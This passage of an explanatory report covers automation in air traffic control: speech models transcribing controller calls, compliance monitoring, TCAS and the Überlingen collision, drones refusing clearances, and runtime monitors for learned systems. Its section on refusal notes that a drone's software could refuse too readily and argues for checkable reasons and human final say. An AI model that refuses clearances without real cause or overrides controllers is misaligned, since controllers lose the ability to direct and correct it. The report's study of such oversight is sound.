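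Their own experiment suggests that a map of the traffic would not fully replace overheard radio calls. Five airline crews taxied around a simulated Amsterdam airport in poor visibility. In some runs they had a display of other aircraft but no controller, and they often taxied inefficiently, mainly because they were unsure what the others intended to do. These runs removed the controller as well as the radio calls, so they do not measure the effect of data link alone. Still, crews can often learn from overheard instructions who plans to give way, which a map of positions does not show.

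### When software receives the instruction

Automation may eventually both issue instructions and acknowledge them. *Intro to European TBO roadmap* (Nunez, 2026) sets out a European vision for 2045 in which automation issues routine clearances by data link. For uncrewed aircraft, researchers have mostly planned for a remote pilot to answer the controller. *UAS in the Airspace* (2022) reviews proposals to carry the controller's voice to that pilot over a ground network instead of existing links, which are slow and sometimes fail. If the aircraft itself is to answer, its software has to transcribe the controller's speech and turn the instruction into a plan.

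Recognising spoken instructions is much harder over a radio than in a quiet room. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) describes a speech model that got 1.2% of words wrong in clean recordings of simulated control. A version with more training data got 16.7% wrong on real radio calls in Czech-accented English. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about one in six ten-word instructions would be transcribed correctly. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

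Turning the words into an instruction is a separate task. Given written transcripts, Chung's model correctly extracted every call sign, command and value from 21 of 56 test messages. It was good at extracting call signs but much weaker on commands and values. Chung attributes many of the failures to inconsistent labels in the test data. Disagreements over details such as whether the word "at" belongs to a wind speed are harmless.

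Losing a condition changes the instruction. If "after RIVER" is lost from "climb to 35,000 feet after RIVER", the aircraft climbs too early. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested eight language models on 500 controller messages, more than half of which contained a condition. Given only a description of the task, four of the models recovered an average of 19% of the conditions exactly. With worked examples in the prompt, they recovered 59%. The best model without worked examples, GPT-5.4, recovered everything an instruction required in 44% of messages.

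These scores are somewhat harsh, because a model could fail by drawing the boundary of a phrase in the wrong place. Newer models may also do much better. What should outlast the numbers is the way Chang and colleagues score a missing item. Ordinary scores average over the items, so correct ones make up for a missing one. Chang and colleagues instead use a weighted geometric mean,

exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ),

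where wᵢ is the importance of item i, mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which keeps the logarithm finite. In the RIVER example, the call sign and the level each have weight 1 and the condition 0.5. A model that loses only the condition scores 2/2.5 = 0.8 on a weighted average. On the geometric score it gets about 0.1. Controllers' own judgements of which outputs were acceptable correlated better with the geometric score (0.68) than with a standard measure of accuracy (0.44).

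Software can also check people's readbacks. Deng and colleagues' system, which compares each readback with the instruction, classified 91% of exchanges correctly in partly synthetic data. Most of its alarms would still be false, as with conflict alerts. If the system were wrong equally often about good and bad readbacks, in the ten hours from Kansas City it would catch about 8 of the 9 errors and raise about 104 false alarms. Deng and colleagues cite Haneda as a reason for such monitoring, but comparing the readback with the instruction would have found nothing wrong there.

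The same limit applies, more severely, to a machine that reads back the instructions it receives. A pilot's readback gives some evidence of understanding because people tend to repeat what they think they heard. Software can transcribe and repeat a sentence correctly, yet pass something quite different to the autopilot. The readback then tests only the microphone and the transcription. In its discussion of cockpit automation, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warned of "strong but silent partners" that people cannot properly understand. An agent that repeats every word is no easier for the operator to understand.

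A useful reply would therefore come from the plan the software is about to fly, not from the transcript. It would state the instruction as the software interpreted it, the resulting path, any conditions and when the aircraft will start. Suppose an agent misinterprets 2 instructions in 100. Repeating the controller's words would reveal neither error. If a reply based on the plan revealed nine in ten misinterpretations, and controllers noticed seven in nine of those, as they did in Kansas City, about 0.6 misinterpretations per 100 instructions would go unnoticed.

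Airliners with suitable equipment already send the ground the trajectory their flight computer has calculated. Nunez reports that the Maastricht centre uses this data and that all new aircraft in Europe must have the equipment from 2028. A ground system could compare the trajectory with the clearance and find a misunderstanding before the aircraft turns or climbs.

### Holding a drone clear of a runway

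Suppose a drone carrying medical supplies is 1,200 metres north of a runway, flying towards it at 15 metres a second on a route that crosses near the touchdown point. A Boeing 737 is 3 nautical miles from touchdown at 140 knots. The drone would reach the runway in 80 seconds and the airliner in 77. The controller tells the drone to hold clear of the runway until the airliner has landed, and the drone replies "will comply".

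That answer is ambiguous in several ways. "Clear of the runway" might mean 50 metres or 500. If a second airliner is following the first, "the arrival" could be either of them. "Landed" might mean that the wheels have touched down or that the aircraft has left the runway. The software might also treat "until" as permission to cross afterwards, much as the crew at Haneda took a place in the sequence as permission to enter the runway.

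The controller could not learn the answers by watching the drone, at least at first. Suppose the drone should stop 500 metres from the runway and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 56 metres to stop, so it does not need to start slowing down for another 43 seconds. Until then, the controller cannot tell from its flight whether it has understood the instruction. If it then fails to slow down, the controller has 37 seconds before it reaches the runway to notice, call again and wait for a response.

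A fuller reply would let the controller find the mistake within the first few seconds:

| Part of the reply | What the drone reports | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Hold north of the runway | Wrong runway or wrong side |
| Path | A stopping point on the map, 500 metres from the runway | Stopping too close |
| Condition | Until the marked Boeing 737 has left the runway | Wrong aircraft, or too early a release |
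| Afterwards | Wait for clearance to cross | Treating the landing as permission |
| Start | Slowing down in 40 seconds | Acting too late |

The condition for releasing the drone matters most if the airliner abandons its landing and climbs away. Software that waits for the airliner to pass the touchdown point would release the drone underneath it, while software that waits for the airliner to land and leave the runway would keep holding the drone.

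Permission to cross has to be separate because of the second airliner. If that airliner is 4 miles behind the first at the same speed, it will touch down 103 seconds later. Suppose the first takes 50 seconds to leave the runway and the drone then sets off on its own. The drone needs 37 seconds to reach the runway from a standstill, so it would arrive 16 seconds before the second airliner touches down.

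Reading all five lines aloud would use up much of the time they are meant to save and keep other pilots off the frequency. The drone could speak only the condition and what it will do afterwards, which are the hardest to draw, and show the rest on the controller's map. If the drone cannot tell which arrival the controller means, it should ask, and hold in the meantime.

The start time also lets the controller know when to look. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) takes what an aircraft should do from the radio exchange and what it does from surveillance. A reply of "will comply" leaves very little to check against surveillance in the first 43 seconds, whereas "slowing down in 40 seconds" sets a time when the drone's speed has to change.

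## Showing compliance, deviation and refusal

A supervisor with many aircraft cannot watch each one at the moment it is due to act. Compliance monitoring uses software to check continuously whether every aircraft is following the instruction it accepted. It can detect a deviation but cannot show whether the crew forgot the instruction or had a good reason to disobey it, so the reason has to come from the aircraft.

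### Expected path, delay, tolerance and alert

The monitor first works out the path that the clearance implies. It then allows a delay for the crew or software to respond, and a tolerance for ordinary errors in flying and measurement. Let x(t) be the aircraft's measured position and e(t) the position it would have if it started to respond after the permitted delay. With a tolerance T, the monitor raises an alert when

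|x(t) − e(t)| > T.

Designers often require this at several radar updates in a row, so that one bad measurement does not cause an alert.

The drone approaching the runway is an easy case. After 43 seconds, it should start slowing down by 2 metres per second every second. If it does not, then s seconds later it is s² metres ahead of where it should be. A tolerance of 10 metres gives an alert after about 3 seconds and one of 25 metres after 5, so the looser tolerance delays the alert by only about 2 seconds. More than 30 seconds then remain before the drone reaches the runway.

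An airliner drifting off its route is harder to detect. Suppose an airliner flying correctly stays within 1 nautical mile of its route 95% of the time, as a common navigation standard requires, with normally distributed errors. A second airliner, flying at 480 knots, misses a turn and continues straight ahead.

| Tolerance (nautical miles) | Time a compliant aircraft spends outside it | Alert after missing a 30° turn | Alert after missing a 5° turn |
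|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.5 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 1 | 5% | 15 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 22.5 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 2 | 0.01% | 30 seconds | 172 seconds |

With a tolerance of 1 mile and 20 aircraft in the sector, the monitor would flag an average of one aircraft at any moment, even if all were complying. A tolerance of 2 miles nearly eliminates these false alarms, but the alert for the 5° turn then takes almost three minutes. If the next lane is 7 miles away, as in the airspace planned for Project Bluebird's agent Mallard, the aircraft has by then used up the whole margin above the 5-mile minimum. Most airliners navigate more accurately than the standard requires, so a real monitor could do better than the table, but a wider tolerance would still mean fewer false alarms and later alerts.

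The delay before the monitor flags a crew involves a similar compromise. Given the Swedish average of 20.5 seconds, a monitor that waited only 20 seconds would flag many crews who were about to comply. One that waited a minute would flag few of them, but an airliner covers 8 miles in that time. If the reply gives a start time, the monitor can use that instead of a fixed delay.

Comparing the flight computer's route with the clearance can give an even earlier warning. NATS's *Digital skies advancing air traffic control with ADS-C technology* (2023) describes a successful test of detecting discrepancies and showing them to the controller, part of a project on reports that aircraft send automatically by data link. This comparison cannot catch a crew that has the right route in the computer but is flying by hand in another direction, so it would only supplement position monitoring.

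### Mallard's trigger, action and completion

Mallard's plans contain the information that a compliance monitor needs. Kent and colleagues build them from units that they call planned actions, each with three parts:

P = ⟨C_trigger, A, C_completion⟩.

Mallard issues instruction A once the trigger condition is true, then checks for the completion condition. Completing one planned action often triggers the next. The conditions mostly describe aircraft positions rather than times, so if a headwind slows an aircraft, its next instruction comes later and Mallard does not have to rewrite the plan.

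Take the aircraft from the first example of ensured separation, which is waiting at 32,000 feet below crossing traffic at 33,000 and wants to climb to 35,000. The live display that Kent and colleagues propose would mark where Mallard expects to issue the climb. An operator could see more than that at each stage:

| Stage | What the operator could see |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the trigger | "Climb to 35,000 feet once past the crossing aircraft and 5 miles clear, in about 4 minutes" |
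| Instruction sent | "Climb sent, no reply yet" |
| Accepted | "Climb accepted, due to start within 60 seconds" |
| Under way | The present level beside the expected one |
| Complete | "Level at 35,000 feet", and the next trigger |
| Overdue | "Accepted 60 seconds ago, still at 32,000 feet" |

A person should check the wording of the trigger. "When more than 5 miles apart" would be wrong here, because the two aircraft are already 30 miles apart and the climb would start at once. Mallard has a separate condition for aircraft that have passed each other, and using it in the plan avoids this mistake. An operator who saw only a mark on the map might not notice that the condition was missing.

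The unit has no deadline of its own. If a condition never becomes true, the aircraft will eventually miss the level or position agreed with the next sector, and Mallard's repeated simulations should detect this and prompt a new plan. An operator would benefit from knowing sooner, so the last row of the table needs a time limit, which Kent and colleagues' definition does not include.

### Four states for a drone flight

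In drone traffic, a deviation matters to other companies as well as to the drone's own supervisor. ASTM International's F3548-21, the main industry standard for exchanging flight plans between service providers, therefore gives each flight one of four states.

| State | Meaning | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan meets the rules for avoiding other flights, but is not yet in use | The drone's operator and other providers that follow traffic in the same airspace |
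| Activated | The drone is flying within its planned blocks of airspace, or is about to | The same |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks or times, but may return to them | The same, with the airspace it may now occupy |
| Contingent | The drone cannot return to its plan, for instance because it is making an emergency landing | The same, until the flight ends |

A nonconforming flight can become activated again, whereas a contingent flight can only end, so other operators can tell whether to wait for the drone to return or plan around it. The states do not include a reason. The standard covers only messages between service providers, so controllers and the pilots of crewed aircraft have to learn about a stray drone some other way.

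EU Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in "U-space", the airspace that member states designate for drone traffic services. A drone operator there must ask to activate its flight authorisation before take-off and wait for confirmation. Each authorisation states how far the drone may deviate. Member states decide whether to require a "conformance monitoring service". Where they do, the provider must alert the operator if the drone exceeds these limits. It must also alert other drone operators nearby, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic control units, which must acknowledge the alert.

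In the United States, Part 107, the ordinary rule for small drones, does not require compliance monitoring because it is written for pilots who can see their drones. Companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have done so under individual approvals with their own conditions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. It would require operators to have a way to avoid conflicts between flight plans and a way to monitor compliance in much of the airspace they would use.

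### The Überlingen collision

The most thoroughly documented case of an unexplained deviation involved two crewed aircraft. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Their paths crossed in airspace controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs to the second what followed.

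One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. Maintenance had switched off the visual conflict alert and disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller did not know the alert was off because the screen did not show it. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft 128 seconds before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

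| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | |
| 43 | | | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The crew starts the descent, and TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, which the captain begins about 2 seconds later | |
| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
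| 32 | | | An audible conflict alert sounds, but nobody notices it |
| 29 | The crew acknowledges a second instruction to descend | | The controller repeats the instruction, more urgently |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | The controller does not take in the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the descent continues | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

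All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after their advisory. The first part was unintelligible because both pilots spoke at once, and the rest coincided with a call from a delayed Airbus on the other frequency. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, assumed the conflict was over and turned back to the Airbus.

Compliance monitoring would have shown the Tupolev as compliant, since its crew was doing what the controller had asked. It would have flagged the Boeing for leaving 36,000 feet without a clearance. But with a tolerance of 300 feet, this alert would probably have come less than 20 seconds before the collision, about 10 seconds after the controller's second instruction. It also would not have shown that the Boeing was descending on an advisory and that the Tupolev therefore had to climb.

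The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. The aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. ICAO's procedures now require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and they forbid manoeuvres in the opposite direction to the advisory. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states the same duty.

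TCAS advisories take precedence over a controller's instructions, even when those instructions would also have worked, because TCAS coordinates the advisories between aircraft. The aircraft separate if both crews follow their advisories, but both may descend if one crew instead follows a controller who cannot see either advisory.

Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path, and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew reports that it is resuming its clearance and the controller acknowledges. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, therefore tells crews to report both the deviation and the return to clearance.

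The division of responsibility depends on a radio call from pilots who are busy avoiding a collision. Over Fribourg in Switzerland in 2011, a business jet was climbing on a TCAS advisory when a controller told its crew to descend, and they did. TCAS then had to reverse the advisories to both aircraft.

### How often pilots follow advisories

The rule works only if pilots obey it, and early compliance was poor. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that pilots ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50% of advisories, and that only a minority of those who ignored them were following a controller's explicit instruction. Pilots who responded typically changed altitude by 600 feet, twice what the manual recommended.

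*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to assess more than 1,000 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. It assessed them in two ways, and the results show how much a compliance figure depends on the delay and tolerance used to calculate it.

The stricter method compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory requires. The other compares it with the speed the pilot could have reached by then, allowing 5 seconds to react and then an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. It also allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute.

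Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. After 8 seconds, the pilot has had 3 seconds to act, so the aircraft should be climbing at no more than

2,100 − 3 × 483 + 300 ≈ 950 feet per minute.

An aircraft still climbing at 900 feet per minute passes this test, but the stricter method can count it as doing the opposite of what TCAS ordered.

| Response 8 seconds after the advisory | Stricter method | Method allowing for reaction time |
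|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Nearly all the apparent disobedience in the "opposite" row came from aircraft that had not yet had time to level off. The second method, which Michalski and Drozdowski call "Method B", is fairer to pilots. It is the recommended method, and IATA planned to add indicators based on it to its dashboard for airlines in 2025. But even among advisories that lasted 12 seconds or more, pilots had followed only 55% by then under the stricter method and 54% under the other, so slow reactions do not explain the remaining failures.

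Pilots complied least with the most demanding orders. Even with the allowance for reaction time, they followed only 30% of orders to climb and 34% of orders to descend. Airline pilots complied more often overall than pilots of business aircraft, at 59% against 40%. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, and some may have had the other aircraft in sight. Radar also measures vertical speed imperfectly. Still, it is often wrong to assume that a pilot who receives an advisory is following it correctly.

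On an average day, about 50 of some 8,700 airline flights had TCAS in a mode that shows traffic but does not issue resolution advisories. Crews may not notice, because the traffic display still works. Like Zurich's missing conflict alert, this is a reason to show operators which protections are switched off, since they cannot tell from the absence of warnings.

### Sending advisories to the controller's screen

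After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO begin developing an automatic link to send advisories to controllers. The idea had already been tested in the United States. The National Research Council described two simulator trials, which relied mainly on the opinions of ten air traffic control specialists, and a field test in Boston. Modern transponders already send the messages that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed, so the equipment is not the obstacle.

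Controllers generally like the idea of seeing TCAS advisories on their screens. Thirty controllers from ten European centres tried this in a 2003 experiment, and most found clear operational benefits, according to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). The main hope, Kaminski-Morrow reported for Flight International in 2006, was to stop controllers from unknowingly contradicting TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop Report*, from the same year, records agreement that there was a benefit, but also "potential problems and grey areas".

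Timing is one of these problems. At Überlingen, the controller gave the first instruction before any advisory existed to display, and the second 7 seconds after the advisories. If the radar updated every 4 seconds, as in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, a message could have taken up to 4 seconds to reach the screen, leaving the controller at least 3 seconds to see it and withhold the second instruction. This would have been far better than a radio report after 23 seconds, but a slower radar could have left the controller no time.

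Filtering out false messages takes more time. Michalski and Drozdowski discarded advisories that appeared in only one radar update, along with corrupted and inconsistent ones. A live display that waited for a second update would show fewer false advisories but could delay real ones by 4 seconds. At Überlingen, an advisory delayed that long would have appeared too late to stop the second instruction. A false advisory, though, could make a controller withhold an instruction that an aircraft needs.

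The hardest problem is deciding when the controller's responsibility ends. Suppose the screen shows an advisory ordering an aircraft to climb, but the crew has not reported anything. If the controller's responsibility ends when the advisory appears, and the crew is among the many who do not follow it, then neither the controller nor the crew is resolving the conflict. If responsibility ends only when the crew reports the advisory, a controller who can already see it remains formally responsible for separating an aircraft that would be dangerous to instruct.

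*Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* concluded that sending resolution advisories from aircraft to controllers was technically feasible and might improve safety, but lacked the data to measure by how much. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014) confirmed feasibility again in simulations at Langen in Germany, but reached no firm conclusion on the procedure, the display or the effect on safety. The simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories, so the team collected no quantitative results. Some countries now use such a downlink, but there is no international procedure for what controllers should do with it.

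There is still a good case for a very simple display. *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* argues from what is known about situation awareness that the information should be as simple as possible, preferably on an existing display. One option is to show a mark beside the aircraft's actual vertical speed that means "give no climb or descent instructions". The controller would not have to work out the advisory or assume that the crew was following it. The mark would limit what the controller may do to that aircraft, but responsibility could still stay with the controller until the crew's report.

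### What a refusing system must state

A pilot is justified in disobeying the controller to follow an advisory, or when the aircraft cannot make an instructed climb. Deviations by software that flies aircraft will sometimes be equally justified. The controller then needs to know that the aircraft is deviating, why, what it is doing instead and when it will resume the clearance.

Today's radio phrases give only part of this information. A crew responding to an advisory says "TCAS RA", which conveys the deviation and its reason but not its direction. The crew later reports that it is clear of the conflict and returning to its clearance. Omitting the direction keeps the first call short, and the controller is not supposed to act on the direction anyway. But a controller with other aircraft above and below has to wait for the radar to show which of them needs a warning.

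Suppose the hospital drone is told to hold 500 metres north of the runway until both airliners have landed and left it. The drone would reach its stopping point after about 50 seconds, and the second airliner would leave the runway after 230 seconds, so the drone would have to hover for 180 seconds. If its battery allows only 120 seconds of hovering, it should refuse at once, while the controller still has time to choose something else.

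| What the controller needs to know | What the drone could report |
|---|---|
| That it is deviating | Cannot hold for both arrivals, but will stay north of the runway |
| Why | Battery allows 120 seconds of hovering, and the hold needs 180 |
| What it is doing instead | Stopping at the holding point, then landing at a marked site to the north after 100 seconds of hovering |
| When it will resume | Not on this battery, and only with a new clearance to cross |

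The first line also includes the part of the instruction that the drone will still follow. "Unable" alone would not show whether the drone will cross the runway. Airline pilots make the same distinction when they follow an advisory to climb but continue a turn the controller requested.

The reason for a refusal should include figures that the controller or the service provider can check. Given "120 seconds against 180", the controller might move the drone's hold closer to the landing site or, if there is a safe gap, let it cross between the two arrivals. The controller could not identify either option from "safety constraint" alone. The figures also help reviewers check later whether the drone refused too readily, for instance because its software overestimated the reserve charge it needed.

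TCAS takes precedence over the controller because only seconds remain, the advisories are coordinated between the aircraft, and everyone knows the rule in advance. These reasons usually don't apply to an agent that objects to a clearance several minutes before a conflict, so they do not justify giving it the last word, and a person has time to hear its reason and decide. The drone's battery is different because the controller can overrule the drone's choice of landing site but cannot extend the remaining charge.

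## Situations the system cannot resolve, and how it can recognise them

An unresolved situation is a state of traffic for which the system has no solution it can show to be safe. There may be no safe solution, the search may have missed one, the data may be too poor to tell, or the traffic may lie outside the design's assumptions. An agent in this situation may have no figures to explain why it has no safe plan, whereas the hospital drone could give figures for its refusal because its software had calculated that the battery would run out.

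### Four ways to end up without a safe plan

Suppose an airliner has climbed to the wrong level and is flying head-on towards another 8 miles away, both at 480 knots. They will be 5 miles apart in 11 seconds. Even if both crews reacted within 5 seconds and changed level in opposite directions at 4,000 feet a minute, they would be only about 830 feet apart vertically by then, and a turn would take far longer to work. Software can recognise such a situation on its own by calculating the result of the most favourable response possible. If that response fails to keep the aircraft separated, every real one will too. These two aircraft will lose separation, but their crews still have 30 seconds to avoid a collision.

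Detect-and-avoid software, which guides remote pilots away from other traffic, already treats situations where a drone can no longer keep the required distance as a separate case. NASA's DAIDALUS software then shows the manoeuvres that would restore that distance. The conclusion that the distance can't be kept is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the alerts in DAIDALUS assume that neither aircraft manoeuvres.

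A failed search is much weaker evidence, because there may be safe plans that the system didn't try. Kent and colleagues, for example, limit Mallard's search to three successive changes, each aimed at one conflict. Suppose four pairs of aircraft are in conflict in different parts of the sector, and a simple change of lane would resolve each. A controller would deal with the pairs in turn, but the algorithm as published would try every combination of three changes and fail because each leaves a conflict unresolved.

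The limit can be raised, but the search then takes more computation. With six strategies for each conflict, three changes give 216 combinations and four give 1,296, and Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic to test each one. Recording why the search ended would also be an improvement, and would take less computation. The published algorithm returns the same empty result whether it ran out of strategies or reached the limit, although only reaching the limit suggests that a longer search might succeed.

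Poor data can leave the system unable to judge any plan. Suppose an airliner is climbing from 31,000 to 35,000 feet when its transponder stops reporting its level, and another aircraft is about to cross at 33,000. Sending the second aircraft up or down could bring it closer to the first, depending on the first one's level. Software can easily detect this missing value. Predictions also become unreliable when every value is present but slightly wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* calculates that position and speed errors reduce the chance of detecting a drone conflict to below 50% when the drones will lose separation exactly at the look-ahead limit. Roughly half the errors push the predicted loss of separation beyond that limit, and some of the others make the drones appear to miss each other.

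A plausible but false value is harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 would look reasonable on either scale.

The design assumptions can fail even when the data are perfect. Mallard's plans assume that aircraft comply with clearances and stay within a mile of their lanes, and that there is no severe weather. If a thunderstorm builds across two lanes, crews will ask to fly around it, but Mallard's simulation could still show both lanes as free of conflict because the simulated aircraft fly straight through the storm. More searching would not reveal this problem, so the agent needs a separate check on the weather.

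### Operating limits and second opinions

Engineers can write such assumptions down as operating limits and have the system check them continuously. Regulators call the full set of conditions the operational design domain. An engineer can verify a simple limit, such as one on wind speed or the number of aircraft, but the system can enforce it only if it measures that quantity.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. Among other conditions, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, banked by no more than 10°, and flying in clear daylight without fog or rain. The image dataset had no weather records, so the monitor could check the aircraft's position and attitude but not whether there was fog or rain.

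Software that learns from examples can give a wrong answer even when it stays within the limits. Hodge and colleagues distinguish cases that the training data barely covered from cases that it covered but the model learned wrongly, and a limit would not catch either kind.

A system can check one predictor against another if they use different information. One might project an aircraft's position from its flight plan and the forecast wind, while the other extends its radar track. If their predicted positions for ten minutes ahead are 6 miles apart, at least one is wrong, though the comparison does not show which.

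Agreement between predictors is reassuring only if they tend to fail at different times. Suppose each is badly wrong in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If half of each predictor's failures come from the same faulty radar, both will be wrong in about one case in 200, and their wrong predictions may well agree.

### A test for unfamiliar inputs

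Limits and comparisons cover only what somebody thought to check. A statistical test instead measures how closely an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues use four properties of each camera image: its brightness, its colour saturation, the number of edges in it and its entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixels are. For each property i, they fit a curve to the training images. Let Fᵢ(zᵢ) be the share of training images with a lower value than the new image's value, zᵢ. Their test is equivalent to computing the score

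s = minᵢ min(Fᵢ(zᵢ), 1 − Fᵢ(zᵢ))

and rejecting the image if s falls below a threshold, such as 0.01. An image darker than all but 0.4% of the training images scores 0.004 at most, so the test rejects it.

The test misses a hazard if it accepts an image that the runway detector misreads, and makes a false rejection if it rejects an image that the detector reads correctly. As with conflict alerts, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

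Checking one property at a time also misses strange combinations. Airliners generally fly faster over the ground at higher levels. Suppose the correlation between level and speed is 0.9, and an aircraft is 1.5 standard deviations higher than average but 1.5 slower. Neither value is remarkable alone. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account. For two values x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ,

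D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²).

This gives 45 for the high, slow aircraft and 2.4 for the equally high but fast one. If the values are normally distributed, only 1% of familiar aircraft exceed 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would flag the first aircraft and accept the second.

### How well recent monitors perform

Most recent aviation results concern cameras that find runways, rather than agents that separate traffic. Dario and colleagues tried their detector on 2,212 simulated images, mostly of good quality, and by a strict standard it made an error on 20.2% of them. They tested three monitors, separately and together: one for the operating limits, one for unfamiliar images, and one for the detector's behaviour. The third monitor records the range of internal values the detector produced when it was right in training, and flags values outside that range.

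| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Detector's behaviour | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

These percentages follow from the published figures, and they are less encouraging than the headline result that the three monitors together halved the undetected errors, from 20.2% of images to 10.5%. The monitors rejected 41% of images to catch 48% of the errors, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41%. On the images they accepted, the system was almost as likely to be wrong as it had been on the full set. On ordinary images, the test for unfamiliar inputs did hardly better than chance.

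The monitors also rejected many good images, amounting to 31.1% of all the images. Some of these lay outside the operating limits, where the system should not be working even if it is right. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

The same test did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the test caught most of these errors, leaving undetected errors on 1.2% of all images. However, it also rejected about 94% of the images that the detector had read correctly, so the system was effectively switched off. That may be acceptable if thick fog is rare.

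A medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the test rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as when they were undamaged, evidently because the blur did not change the four properties much.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a neural network's internal representation of an image to judge whether the network has found enough of a runway to support its answer. The researchers broke this representation into 512 recurring patterns, many of which correspond to things like runway edges and threshold markings. The monitor needed only about 34 of them. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time.

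This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers made the bad images by cropping out all four corners of the runway and fitted the monitor to other images made the same way. A straight road that looks like a runway would be a harder test.

A monitor can also compare what a model predicts with what happens next. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), a model trained on approaches to an otherwise empty docking area predicted the camera's view. A mismatch between the predicted and actual views indicated that another spacecraft was already docked. The method classified 44 of 45 approaches correctly (98%), but with so few approaches, the true rate could be several points lower.

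### When a new situation looks familiar

All these methods struggle when a new situation closely resembles a familiar one, because the system may be confident but wrong. This happened in Britain on 28 August 2023. NATS has software that extracts the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. It had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 when it received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

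According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software then searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan. It then accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France, because the original plan also contained DVL, although there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

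A credibility check then found that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it, and the software shut down rather than pass bad data to controllers. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feeds, but it processed the same plan with the same logic and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. The flight plan was valid, and the failure required a combination of six attributes, so a test of one property at a time would probably have accepted the plan.

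In this case a simple check could catch the mistake because the result was absurd, but some mistakes produce plausible results. Suppose a crew has unknowingly tuned its radio to the wrong frequency. The aircraft flies straight on at its cleared level, exactly as it would if the crew were listening, so an agent that relies on surveillance data will confidently but wrongly predict that the aircraft will turn when told to.

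No monitor that uses only the same data can do better. If a familiar situation and a new one produce identical data, the monitor has to accept both or reject both. If they produce merely similar data, some errors are still unavoidable. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probability densities of the monitored values z in familiar and new situations. Then for any monitor,

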